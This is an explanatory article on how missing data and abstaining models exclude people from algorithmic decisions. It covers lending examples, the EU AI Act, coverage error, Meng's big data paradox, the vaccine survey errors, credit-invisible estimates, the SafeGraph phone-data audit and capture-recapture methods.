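| Correct when it answers everyone | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 1,700 of 2,000 (85%) |
| Correct when it may abstain | 855 of 900 (95%) | 495 of 600 (82.5%) | 1,350 of 1,500 (90%) |
| Correct, as a share of all patients | 85.5% | 49.5% | 67.5% |

Accuracy goes up for both groups, and a developer could truthfully advertise 90 percent accuracy. But the gap between the groups widens from 10 percentage points to 12.5, and 400 patients in the second group get no answer, although the system would have been right about 305 of them. Whether the change is an improvement depends on what happens to those 400 patients. It probably is if a specialist sees them all within a week.

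Abstaining can even lower a model's accuracy on the members of a group who still get an answer. Suppose a model is right about 40 of 100 people in a group, and it withholds its answers for the 20 with the lowest confidence scores. If 12 of those 20 answers were right, the model is now right about 28 of the remaining 80, or 35 percent. This happens when the model's wrong answers in the group tend to have higher confidence scores than its right ones, for example because it has learned a shortcut that works for most people but fails in that group.

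Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), found on five datasets of images and text that abstaining often widened the accuracy gaps between groups and sometimes lowered accuracy for the group that already had the lowest. They traced this largely to how accurate the model was for each group when it answered every case. When they first trained models to be about equally accurate across groups, abstaining improved accuracy for every group, so a developer should close the accuracy gap before letting a model abstain.

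*Fair Classifiers that Abstain without Harm* (Yin and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for choosing which cases to leave undecided so that the remaining decisions meet a fairness criterion and no group's accuracy falls. This protects the people who get an answer, but a developer who uses the method still has to limit how many people in each group get none, and provide for them.

### A report on non-answers

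Reports should therefore always give a system's accuracy among the people it answered together with the number of people it did not answer. A useful report starts with everyone who made a request and records what eventually happened to each person who got no answer. Here is an invented report for a lender with 1,000 applicants in each group.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
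| No score because no record was found | 20 | 120 |
| No score because the record was too thin | 30 | 80 |
| All applicants without a score | 50 (5%) | 200 (20%) |
| Loan officer reviewed the application | 40 | 80 |
| Loan officer approved it | 24 | 48 |
| Application expired with no decision | 10 (1%) | 120 (12%) |

The loan officers approved 60 percent of the applications they reviewed in each group, so comparing their decisions would not reveal a problem. But they reviewed 80 percent of the unscored applications from the first group and only 40 percent of those from the second. Because applicants in the second group were also four times as likely to have no score, they were 12 times as likely to get no decision. The lender could give more applicants a decision by adding loan officers, without changing the model.

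The lender should also count applications in which the software filled in a missing value, since their scores look like any others. Applicants whose group is unknown should have their own column, because dropping them would leave them out of the results again. The report should also include how long each decision took, because a loan that arrives after six weeks is not much use to someone whose car has broken down.

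### Filling the gap

Tucker doesn't recommend what to do once an auditor has found exclusion, but she does respond to several obvious remedies, including statistical imputation. She says imputation needs some data on the person to work from, and that companies seldom try it. In her research, firms that credit bureaus own or work closely with simply returned no prediction.

Imputing missing data can also turn a missing answer into a refusal. Suppose 80 percent of renters repay, and a lender that has no history for any renter uses that average as each one's chance of repaying. If it lends only to people with at least an 85 percent chance, it will refuse every renter, including the four in five who would have repaid. No scores will be missing from its log. The renters now have a decision they can contest, but the lender has learned nothing new about any of them.

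A rule against missing outputs might push firms to do this. Tucker acknowledges the risk but offers a possible defence of such a rule. An auditor can analyse a bad output and trace its cause, whereas a firm could dodge an audit of its outputs by withholding them. The brokers' results show how inaccurate a forced answer can be. In their slides for *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, Neumann and Tucker list one broker that offered a gender for 2,336 cookies but an age for 33,036. It got the age bracket right 17.8 percent of the time, while chance would have given 18 percent. The researchers could check this because they had the panel members' real ages. A lender has no such check on the applicants it refuses, so Tucker's defence is weak in the situation that matters most to Ruth.

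A human fallback suits Ruth better, because a loan officer can read rent receipts that the model has no field for. It works only if somebody staffs it and applicants don't face extra delay or travel for using it. Kaplan and colleagues ask for an alternative without such penalties wherever identity checks fail. Tucker has a cheaper suggestion: when people ask a credit agency to explain its decision, it should tell them which data it lacked. That would help the loan officer too, because Ruth would know what to bring.

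More data could also help. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), a study using the credit records of 50 million Americans, estimated that more precise information about disadvantaged borrowers would cut the gap in loan approval rates by about half. But somebody has to pay for the data. Tucker cites a service that charges tenants $5 a month, or $60 a year, to report their rent. That is less than the $200 Ruth lost to payday lenders in the earlier example, but the bureaus don't have to include the reports and lenders don't have to consider them. Forcing landlords to report could raise rents, and Tucker says nobody knows how much it would improve the scores.

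Who collects the data matters too. Boston once used an app called Street Bump to detect potholes from the motion of residents' phones as they drove. Tucker describes how poorer neighbourhoods, with fewer smartphones and smaller data plans, sent in less data and risked fewer repairs. The city eventually let only its own staff record the data, so it no longer depended on residents' phones.

Tucker responds to the worry that her proposal would encourage surveillance by saying that it requires firms to document failures, not to gather new data, and that it exempts people who chose to leave no data. In the 2023 paper, she adds that some low-income households may be happy to stay anonymous if they fear what governments or firms could later do with their data.

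Sometimes the best remedy is to stop asking for the data. Kaplan and colleagues report that the problem with vaccines ended when everyone who wanted one could have it, whatever their identity. A lender can't so easily stop asking whether a borrower will repay, but a public agency that uses a broker to check addresses could ask what the check prevents, and compare that with the number of people the agency turns away because of it.

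### The EU AI Act and Tucker's amendments

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including those used for hiring and for judging whether people are creditworthy. Article 10 requires the data used to train, validate and test such a system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete. Developers must take account of the people on whom the system will be used and look for gaps in the data. These requirements improve the training data but don't help an applicant who has no credit file.

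Article 26 comes closer because it requires organisations that use a high-risk system to make sure that any input data they control are also relevant and sufficiently representative. But it does not require them to count the people for whom the input was missing.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some organisations to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. This applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance. Most private employers do not have to write an assessment. Those that must write one have to describe who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm, the arrangements for human oversight, and what they will do if the harm occurs. A careful lender would mention applicants without a score under several of these headings, but a careless one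 could list only the people it expects to score.

None of these duties binds lenders yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027. The National Law Review reports that these include systems for employment and credit assessment. Systems built into products have until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation.

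Tucker would widen the Act's idea of unfair treatment to cover unjustified exclusion due to missing data, add the risk of missing data and missing outputs to the mandatory risk assessments, and make checks for both part of human oversight. The last change would help an applicant like Ruth most, because it would make a person responsible for the empty fields. The first may help auditors. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias among the Omnibus's changes. An auditor who wants to count non-answers by ethnicity needs that kind of permission, and would have a stronger claim to it if the Act treated exclusion as a form of unfairness.

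For the United States, Tucker proposes building on the Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act of 2023, a Senate bill that Congress never passed. It would have required federal agencies that use or oversee AI to have a civil rights office that reports on "bias, discrimination, and other harms". She would add "exclusion" to that list and a duty to identify the risks of missing data and missing outputs. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025, which would give the Federal Trade Commission a larger role in regulating AI, does not mention exclusion either.

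Her American version also includes "representation audits" to find out who may lack the data a system needs. These audits could cover people who never made a request. A lender would first need to know how many people live in the area it serves and how many of them have a credit file, and it would need an outside source for at least the first number.

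## How can an outside count show who is missing from a dataset?

A census or another official count can often supply that outside number. An auditor can compare it with the number of people in a dataset to calculate what share of the target population is missing. If the official count has separate totals for neighbourhoods or age groups, the auditor can also see which have the lowest coverage. The comparison needs totals rather than names, so it can include Ruth even though nobody at the lender has heard of her.

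### How far missing people can change a result

Suppose a dataset covers 90 percent of the people whom a system affects, and 2 percent of those covered have come to some harm. Among the missing 10 percent, the figure is 12 percent. The true rate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3 percent, but an auditor who relied on the dataset would report 2 percent. The difference is the *coverage error*:

coverage error = missing share × (rate among covered people − rate among missing people)

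In the example, the error is 0.1 × (2 − 12) = −1 percentage point. The error is zero if nobody is missing, or if the missing people are harmed at the same rate as the people in the data. Even a one-point error can hide much of the harm. Out of every 1,000 people, 18 in the data and 12 outside it are harmed, so the dataset omits 40 percent of the people harmed.

An outside count gives the auditor only the share of people who are missing from the dataset. The auditor needs another source for the rate of harm among them. Without one, the auditor knows only that the true overall rate lies between 1.8 percent, if none of the missing people were harmed, and 11.8 percent, if all of them were.

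Coverage error can also hide a gap between groups. Suppose a dataset covers 98 percent of one group and 80 percent of another, and in both groups the rate of harm is 2 percent among covered people and 12 percent among missing people. The true rates are 2.2 percent for the first group and 4 percent for the second, but an auditor who compared the groups within the dataset would find a rate of 2 percent in both.

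### Why more data does not help

Collecting more records of the same kind makes this problem harder to notice. If the auditor draws 400 people at random from the covered 90 percent, the estimate is about 2 percent with a margin of error of 1.4 points, so the range of 0.6 to 3.4 percent includes the true rate of 3 percent. With 40,000 people, the margin shrinks to 0.14 points, and the range of 1.9 to 2.1 percent excludes the true rate. The larger sample measures the rate among covered people more precisely, but it also makes the auditor more confident in a wrong estimate for the whole population.

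The statistician Xiao-Li Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of any dataset's average is the product of three terms:

error = data defect correlation × √((N − n) ÷ n) × standard deviation

N is the number of people in the population, and n is the number in the dataset. The standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another; if they were all alike, one record would be enough. The middle term falls to zero as the dataset approaches the whole population. The *data defect correlation* is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the dataset and the quantity the auditor wants to measure. It is negative when people with high values of that quantity are less likely to be in the dataset.

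In the example of 1,000 people, the middle term is √(100 ÷ 900) = 0.333, the standard deviation is √(0.03 × 0.97) = 0.171, and the data defect correlation is −0.176. Multiplying the three terms gives −0.01, the same one-point error as before. Both formulas are exact. Meng's requires only that the recorded values are correct, so it applies equally to a careful random survey and to records a company happens to have.

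The two differ in the size of the correlation. Random sampling from a population of N people keeps it at around 1 ÷ √N. For the roughly 140 million Americans who voted in 2016, that is 0.00008. When people select themselves, or end up in the data through a company's business, the correlation can be larger.

Meng converts the damage into an *effective sample size*, the number of randomly chosen people who would give an equally accurate average. If f is the share of the population in the dataset, this is approximately

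effective sample size = f ÷ (1 − f) ÷ (data defect correlation)²

With a correlation of 0.05, which most researchers would consider negligible, a dataset of half the population has an effective sample size of 1 ÷ 0.0025 = 400. Half of America's eligible voters in 2016 was about 115 million people. Covering 80 percent of the population raises the effective sample size to 4 ÷ 0.0025 = 1,600, which an ordinary polling company could match in a week.

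Much smaller correlations matter too. Meng used a large survey from before the 2016 presidential election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it in the survey. With that correlation, an estimate based on answers from 1 percent of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, is about as accurate as one based on 400 randomly chosen voters.

Population size hardly affects a survey's accuracy when the sample is random, but it matters when the sample is not. Meng showed that, for a fixed correlation between being in the dataset and the value being measured, the error grows with the square root of the population size, relative to the typical error of a random sample of the same size. A defect that is harmless in a local pilot can therefore ruin a national estimate. For example, a correlation of 0.005 produces an error half as large as the typical random-sample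 error in a town of 10,000, but about 79 times as large in a country of 250 million.

An auditor can't calculate the correlation from the dataset itself, because everyone in it is included and so inclusion doesn't vary. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) makes the same point about surveys. Only an outside benchmark can reveal the error. The problem also affects machine learning. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024), on the limits of passively collected data, compares its results to Meng's finding that collecting more data is a very inefficient way to make up for poor sampling.

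### The vaccine surveys

Good benchmarks are rare, but the COVID-19 vaccination campaign created one. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted first doses in the United States while several large surveys asked people whether they had received one. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the CDC's count.

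| Survey | Responses | Source of respondents | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Households with a phone number or email address on file | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | A standing panel recruited by post | 4 points |

The two big surveys overestimated vaccination, and their margins of error were so small that they almost never included the true rate. The small survey's margins included it in 10 of 11 waves. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10. This is plausible because a random sample of nine people is also very inaccurate. If half the population has had the vaccine, its typical error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 9) = 0.167, or about 17 percentage points.

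The benchmark also has errors, because states reported some doses late. Bradley and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison assuming the CDC's figures were off by 5 percent in either direction. The Facebook survey's error was still between 14 and 20 percentage points.

The surveys overestimated vaccination partly because of who answered them. People with no education beyond high school were 39 percent of American adults but only 21 percent of the Facebook sample, even after its designers weighted it by age and gender. These people were also less likely to be vaccinated. But the Household Pulse did adjust for education and race, and its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. When the researchers reweighted one wave of the Axios–Ipsos data using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey did, it overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 points for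 the Facebook survey in the same period. Most of that difference must come from how the surveys found people.

Ipsos gives internet access to panel members who have none at home. One survey wave of about 1,000 people included only 21 such members, yet removing them raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a percentage point. This is a small example of coverage error, since the people an online survey would normally miss were less likely to have had the vaccine.

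The errors also grew, from a few points in January to 17 in May. Bradley and colleagues point out that this could happen even if people answered surveys just as they had before. Vaccination depended at first mostly on who was eligible and later on who wanted it, and people willing to get a vaccine may also be more willing to fill in a questionnaire. A dataset may therefore match its benchmark one year and not the next, even if its owner collects it the same way.

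Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who designed the Facebook survey, replied in *Big data, big problems* that it did overestimate vaccination, but that they built it to detect changes and compare places. By early May, its ranking of states by vaccination rate agreed well with the CDC's, with a rank correlation of 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement. Even in late March, when the correlation was much weaker, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as accurately. Reinhart and Tibshirani also note that the data defect correlation reflects more than poor coverage, because some respondents may have misreported whether they were vaccinated, and better coverage would not fix that.

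No single number can describe a dataset's quality for every purpose. But someone auditing for exclusion usually needs a level, such as the share of renters a lender leaves out, and that is the kind of estimate the two big vaccination surveys got wrong. Even a ranking of places is reliable only if coverage is similarly poor in all of them. Bradley and colleagues add that both surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising, so comparisons over time were unreliable too.

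Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two missed the benchmark. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with official vaccination rates for people aged 18 to 59. Of these, 29 gave estimates that differed significantly from the official rates, and 24 of those estimates were too high. The median error across all 34 surveys was 9.8 points.

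### Subtracting credit records from adults

Researchers have counted credit-invisible adults by subtracting the number of adults who have a credit record from the number of adults in the country. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the American regulator of consumer lending, published the first such estimate. *Data Point* (Brevoort, Grimm and Kambara, 2015) used a sample of one in every 48 records at a national credit bureau in December 2010.

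The first attempt gave an impossible answer. The sample had 4.91 million records, which implied 236 million in the full database, but the census had counted only 235 million adults. That would mean a negative number of adults lacked a record. The fragments described earlier caused the error, because a person with two records offsets a person with none in the total.

Brevoort and colleagues used later data to remove the likely fragments. If a record from 2010 had disappeared by December 2014, they assumed that the bureau had merged it into another file or deleted it. They also dropped records that had no year of birth in either year and records of people who had apparently died or lived outside the 50 states. The subtraction then gave 26 million credit-invisible adults, or 11 percent.

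That number became a standard reference, but it was about twice as high as it should have been. In 2025, Kambara and Luce corrected two mistakes, which worked in opposite directions:

- The original sample omitted records that contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. People with such records therefore looked as if they had none, which made the estimate too high.
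- The original method counted files with only lenders' inquiries as credit records, which made the estimate too low.

Correcting the second mistake alone raised the share from 11.0 to 12.0 percent. Switching to a new sample that included the omitted records then lowered it to 5.8 percent. The total for 2010 fell from 25.9 million people to 13.5 million.

| Estimate | No record | Record but no score | Score |
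|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, as first published | 11.0% | 8.3% | 80.7% |
| 2010, inquiry-only files removed | 12.0% | 7.4% | 80.7% |
| 2010, new sample as well | 5.8% | 12.7% | 81.6% |
| 2020, same method | 2.7% | 9.8% | 87.5% |

The correction hardly changed the last column for 2010. It removed 12 million people from the invisible group, but most of them had a record that was too thin or too old to score, so a lender that requires a score would still have turned them away. The correction matters more for choosing a remedy, since someone whose file holds only a debt in collection needs different help from someone with no file.

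In 2020, 7.0 million of 258 million adults had no credit record. About 32 million adults, including those whose record had no score, were out of reach of a lender like Ruth's. Part of the fall since 2010 is probably real. Kambara and Luce note that the share of households without a bank account also fell over a similar period, from 8.2 to 5.4 percent.

When subtracting one large number from another leaves a small one, a small percentage error in either large number can cause a large percentage error in the result. In 2020 about 251 million adults had a record. If that figure were 1 percent too low, 2.5 million people with records would appear to have none, and they would make up more than a third of the 7.0 million counted as having no record. Using hindsight to correct the data is also slow, because Kambara and Luce needed to know which records had vanished by December 2024 to remove the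 fragments from the 2020 data.

### Which groups have no record?

Brevoort and colleagues also estimated that about 15 percent of Black and Hispanic adults were credit invisible in 2010, compared with 9 percent of white and Asian adults. These figures come from the uncorrected sample, and halving them would not fix them, because the omitted records may have been more common in some groups. If, for example, Black adults were more likely to have a file containing only a debt in collection, the old figures exaggerate the gap. Kambara and Luce leave new breakdowns to future work. The CFPB's *Who are the credit invisibles?*, a guide to helping people with limited credit histories, still gives the 26 million figure and the old findings on race.

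The breakdown has another weakness, which better records would not fix. Credit files don't state a person's race, so Brevoort and colleagues inferred it from neighbourhoods, assuming that everyone of the same age in a census tract was equally likely to have no credit record, whatever their race. If 100 people of a certain age in a tract had no record, and 15 percent of the tract's residents of that age were Black, the researchers counted 15 of the 100 as Black.

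This tends to shrink the gap. If a tract has 500 Black and 500 white adults, and 80 of the Black adults and 20 of the white adults have no record, the true rates are 16 and 4 percent. The method would assign 50 of the 100 adults without a record to each group and report 10 percent for both. Brevoort and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimated the number of Black and Hispanic adults without a record for this reason. This flaw probably narrowed the gap in the old figures, while another may have exaggerated it, and nobody has yet published a figure free of both.

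### When the census misses people too

The outside count also misses people. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census* (2022), the 2020 census got the national total nearly right but missed a net 4.99 percent of Hispanic residents, 3.30 percent of Black residents and 1.48 percent of renters. It overcounted non-Hispanic white residents by 1.64 percent and homeowners by 0.43 percent. (The Bureau estimates these errors with a follow-up survey, which the next section explains.) The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) found that these differences between groups had grown since 2010.

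When a census undercounts a group, subtracting the number of people in a dataset from the census count gives too low an estimate of how many are missing. This happens mostly with the groups an auditor is looking for. In a made-up example, two groups each have a million adults. In the first, 950,000 have a credit record, so 5 percent do not. In the second, 980,000 have one, so 2 percent do not. If the census undercounts the first group by 5 percent and overcounts the second by 1.6 percent, the subtraction shows nobody missing from the first group and 36,000 people missing from the second.

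| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| True number of adults | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Adults with a credit record | 950,000 | 980,000 |
| True share without a record | 5% | 2% |
| Adults in the census | 950,000 | 1,016,000 |
| Share without a record, by subtraction | 0% | 3.5% |

The subtraction now makes the first group seem to have perfect coverage and the second seem to have a problem, when the reverse is true.

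The effect on the CFPB's figures is likely to be smaller. The 2010 census was more accurate, undercounting Black residents by about 2.1 percent and Hispanic residents by 1.5 percent. Brevoort and colleagues warned that these undercounts would make their estimates for both groups too low. For 2020, Kambara and Luce used the Census Bureau's annual population estimates instead of the census count. But when only 2.7 percent of adults have no record, even an error of 1 or 2 percent in a group's population could greatly change its result. An auditor who uses subtraction should first correct each group's total for the known undercount and be wary of any gap smaller than the correction.

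### Checking phone data against voter rolls

Sometimes the outside count is a list made for another purpose. In 2020, American officials and researchers relied heavily on data from SafeGraph, which gathers locations from about 47 million phones, to decide how to respond to COVID-19. The CDC used the data to study social distancing, and California's governor and several large cities used it in setting policy. The phones' owners had agreed to share their location with an app, but SafeGraph didn't disclose which apps supplied the data. To protect privacy, SafeGraph gave researchers only the number of visits to each of 6 million places, such as shops, parks and churches.

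Coston, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits*, tested these data for disparate coverage. Because they couldn't see individual phones, they defined coverage as the share of a place's visitors who appear in the phone data. To calculate it, they needed the true number of visitors to many places and the visitors' ages and races. Polling places are among the very few places that keep such a record.

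North Carolina's voter files list who voted in person on election day in November 2018, with their age, race and precinct. The researchers linked each precinct to its polling place, and each polling place to a location in SafeGraph's data. They discarded doubtful matches and dropped schools, where traffic varied too much from day to day. That left 558 polling places, about a fifth of the state's total, where 539,607 people had voted. These voters closely resembled the state's voters as a whole in age and race.

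Not everyone who visits a community centre on election day is there to vote, so Coston and colleagues subtracted the centre's normal traffic, estimated as the average of the day before and the day after. For example, if SafeGraph recorded 32 phones at a centre on election day, 10 on Monday and 14 on Wednesday, normal traffic is 12 phones and the other 20 are counted as voters' phones. If 1,000 people voted there, coverage is 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2 percent.

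Coverage was lower at places with more voters over 65 and at places with more non-white voters. The rank correlations were −0.14 for age and −0.11 for race, which are weak but unlikely to be due to chance.

This pattern could appear even if the phone data covered everyone equally. Perhaps younger people tend to vote at busy community centres and older people at quiet fire stations. If the subtraction removed too little of the normal traffic at busy places, coverage would appear higher where voters were young. The pattern should then appear on ordinary days too, so the researchers ran a *placebo test*. They repeated the whole calculation for 40 other weekdays in October and November, using each day's phone traffic but keeping the election-day voters. No voters came on those days, so any correlation had to come from the places themselves.

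The correlation on election day was more negative than on any of the 40 other days, for both age and race. If election day were no different from the rest, it would have a 1 in 41 chance (2.4 percent) of ranking lowest. Polling places with younger voters also tended to have more non-white voters, so Coston and colleagues then analysed age and race together. Election day still ranked lowest of the 41 days for age, and second lowest for race.

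Phone ownership can explain part of the result. Coston and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 96 percent of American adults under 30 had a smartphone, compared with 53 percent of those over 65. But ownership barely differed by race, at 82 percent for white, 80 percent for Latino and 79 percent for Black adults. The racial gap must have other causes, such as which apps people use or whether they share their location.

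To show how this could affect a policy, the researchers imagined an agency that hands out supplies, such as masks, in proportion to traffic. They split the polling places at the median for age and for race, and compared each group's share of the phone traffic with its share of the voters.

| Polling places | Share by phone data | Share by voters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, more white | 33% | 25% | +33% |
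| Younger, less white | 33% | 35% | −5% |
| Older, more white | 19% | 18% | +9% |
| Older, less white | 13% | 21% | −37% |

Out of 10,000 masks, the older, less white places would get about 1,300 instead of 2,100. Only the first and last differences are statistically significant, but the last one concerns the people at greatest risk from the virus. Stanford HAI's *Finding the COVID-19 Victims that Big Data Misses* (2021) reports that traffic to younger, largely white places was more than four times as likely to appear in the data as traffic to older, non-white ones. The shares in the table imply a ratio of about two, so the higher figure probably comes from comparing more extreme places.

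Ranking places by phone traffic would also be unfair. If the agency put testing sites at the places with the most traffic, each extra percentage point of voters over 65 would lower a place's rank by about five positions out of 558, relative to its rank by real turnout. Comparisons between places are biased here because coverage differs between them, so this data can't be defended as a way to compare places, as the Facebook survey's designers could defend theirs.

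### Why the vendor's own check found no problem

SafeGraph had already checked its data and concluded that they were "well-sampled across demographic categories". Coston and colleagues praise the company for publishing the analysis and its code, but SafeGraph's method could not have detected most of what they found.

SafeGraph didn't know the race or age of its phones' owners. It guessed each phone's home neighbourhood from where the phone spent the night, and gave the phone that neighbourhood's average characteristics. Imagine a neighbourhood that is half Black and half white, where SafeGraph has ten phones, all belonging to white residents. The method would record five Black owners and five white ones, so the sample would appear to match the neighbourhood's racial mix. Brevoort and colleagues made the same assumption about credit records, and it hides differences within a neighbourhood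 in the same way.

SafeGraph then added up the neighbourhoods and compared the national totals with the census, so too many phones in one area could make up for too few in another. Some neighbourhoods had four times as many phones as residents, which suggests that many of the guessed homes were wrong. The company also checked only one characteristic at a time. The data covered white people better and older people worse, and because white Americans are older on average, these two gaps partly offset each other. Checking race or age alone would therefore understate both gaps and miss how poor coverage is for people who are both older and non-white.

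### What the voter rolls leave out

Because the audit measured places, it shows that SafeGraph missed a larger share of visitors to polling places with many older voters, but it can't show that the older voters were the ones missed. This distinction matters little to an agency that sends supplies to places, but it would matter to a lender that scores individuals.

The estimates for single places are very noisy. Where SafeGraph recorded 20 extra phones, the number of voters ranged from about 300 to 2,300. Age and race together explained only about 4 percent of the variation in coverage between places. An agency could reasonably use the audit to adjust its totals for large groups of places, but not to correct the count at a particular church. Coston and colleagues suggest weighting the data to make such adjustments, but this requires knowing the age and race of a place's visitors, which is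 usually the missing information.

The placebo test also can't rule out explanations that apply only on election day. Perhaps only some polling places close to other visitors that day, or older voters leave their phones at home. The researchers think both unlikely but had no data to test them. Repeating the audit elsewhere would take a lot of manual work, because polling places change with every election and no national database lists them.

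The audit covered only people who voted in person in one state. The researchers suspect that the gaps are wider in the general population, because voters are older and whiter than other adults, but they did not observe anyone outside this group. Someone who isn't registered to vote and doesn't carry a smartphone appears in neither the voter count nor the phone count, so SafeGraph's failure to cover her doesn't lower the coverage rate.

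## How can missing people be counted when no complete list exists?

An auditor can't name the people missing from two lists, but can estimate their number from the overlap between the lists. Statisticians call this *capture-recapture*, after the way ecologists count animals. To count the fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark and release them, then catch a second batch. If half the fish in the second batch are marked, the first catch must have been about half the fish in the lake. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (Das, Kennedy and Jewell, 2021) traces the simplest version of the method to an 1896 study of plaice. Researchers have since used it to estimate the number of pages on the web and the number of people killed in wars.

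### The two-list estimate

Suppose a charity has a list of 600 people in a city who need help with their rent, a legal clinic has a list of 500, and 300 people are on both. The charity's list therefore includes 60 percent of the clinic's clients. If those clients are typical of everyone who needs help, the charity's list also includes 60 percent of everyone, so the total is 1,000 (600 ÷ 0.6). The two lists include 800 different people (600 + 500 − 300), which leaves 200 on neither.

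total = people on first list × people on second list ÷ people on both

The formula comes from treating the lists as two independent draws. If N people need help, the chance of being on the charity's list is 600 ÷ N and the chance of being on the clinic's is 500 ÷ N. The expected number on both is N × (600 ÷ N) × (500 ÷ N), or 300,000 ÷ N. Setting this equal to the 300 people the auditor found gives N = 1,000.

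Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell (2026), in *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates*, list four assumptions behind this calculation:

- The population is *closed*, meaning that nobody joins or leaves it between the two lists.
- The auditor matches people correctly.
- The lists are *independent*, so being on one doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other.
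- Everyone has the same chance of being on a given list. (An auditor can relax this by analysing groups separately, so that chances need to be equal only within each group.)

The table shows what the auditor would estimate in a city where 1,000 people need help, if one thing went wrong at a time.

| What goes wrong | First list | Second list | Both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600 | 500 | 300 | 1,000 |
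| A fifth of the people move away and others replace them | 600 | 500 | 240 | 1,250 |
| The auditor misses 50 true matches | 600 | 500 | 250 | 1,200 |
| The auditor makes 50 false matches | 600 | 500 | 350 | 857 |
| The first list has 60 duplicate entries | 660 | 500 | 300 | 1,100 |
| Being on one list makes the other likelier | 600 | 500 | 400 | 750 |
| Being on one list makes the other less likely | 600 | 500 | 200 | 1,500 |
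| The same people are easy to find for both lists | 600 | 500 | 390 | 769 |
| Another 200 people avoid every list (true total 1,200) | 600 | 500 | 300 | 1,000 |

Missed matches are a particular risk among the groups an auditor most wants to count. Poorer people change their phone numbers more often, which is one reason credit bureaus end up with more than one file for the same person. An auditor who matches records by phone number will therefore overestimate how many poorer people are missing.

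Dependence between the lists can have simple causes. If the charity refers people to the clinic, the overlap grows and the estimate falls. If people stop looking for help once either organisation has taken them on, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. With only two lists, the auditor can't test for dependence, because that would require knowing how many people are on neither list.

Unequal chances of being listed distort the estimate even when neither organisation influences the other. In the second-to-last row, 500 confident people have a 90 percent chance of being on the charity's list and an 80 percent chance of being on the clinic's. For 500 wary people, the chances are 30 and 20 percent. Most people on both lists are confident, so the auditor concludes that the lists are nearly complete. If the auditor knows who is wary, separate calculations give the right answer for each group: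 450 × 400 ÷ 360 = 500, and 150 × 100 ÷ 30 = 500.

The error in the last row is the hardest to detect. The extra 200 people stay away from both organisations, perhaps because they fear that either would report them to the immigration authorities, so they affect none of the three numbers in the formula. Capture-recapture counts people who could have been on the lists but happened to be missed, so it leaves out anyone who had no chance of being on a list.

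### The follow-up survey to the 2020 census

The U.S. Census Bureau used this method to estimate the undercounts described in the previous section. The census was the first list, and the Bureau made the second in about 10,000 blocks across the country, according to *The Post-Enumeration Survey* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2021). Interviewers listed the homes and people there from scratch and asked where everyone had lived on April 1, 2020. Staff then matched the answers to the census records.

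Much of the survey's design keeps it independent of the census. As the National Academies explain, the Bureau drew up a new address list for the survey, since any home missing from the census list would otherwise be missing from both. It also kept the two operations separate and allowed for the chance of being counted to vary by race, ethnicity and whether people rented or owned their homes. The survey sampled 161,000 addresses and obtained 114,000 interviews.

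The Bureau estimated that the census failed to count 18.8 million people correctly, or 5.8 percent of the population living in households. The national total was only 782,000 too low because the census also contained about 7 million duplicate or mistaken entries and about 11 million people whom the Bureau had added statistically when it lacked usable answers. Some of the 18.8 million may be among those additions. The net error for a group can therefore be much smaller than its number of omissions.

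| Group | Net error | Share omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic white | +1.64% | 3.5% |
| Asian | +2.62% | 3.5% |
| Black | −3.30% | 10.2% |
| Hispanic | −4.99% | 10.5% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native, on reservations | −5.64% | 13.5% |

The second column is enough to correct a group's total, but the third is more useful for finding out who is missing, because a person the census left out is still missing even if a neighbour is counted twice. Black and Hispanic residents were about three times as likely as non-Hispanic white residents to be omitted.

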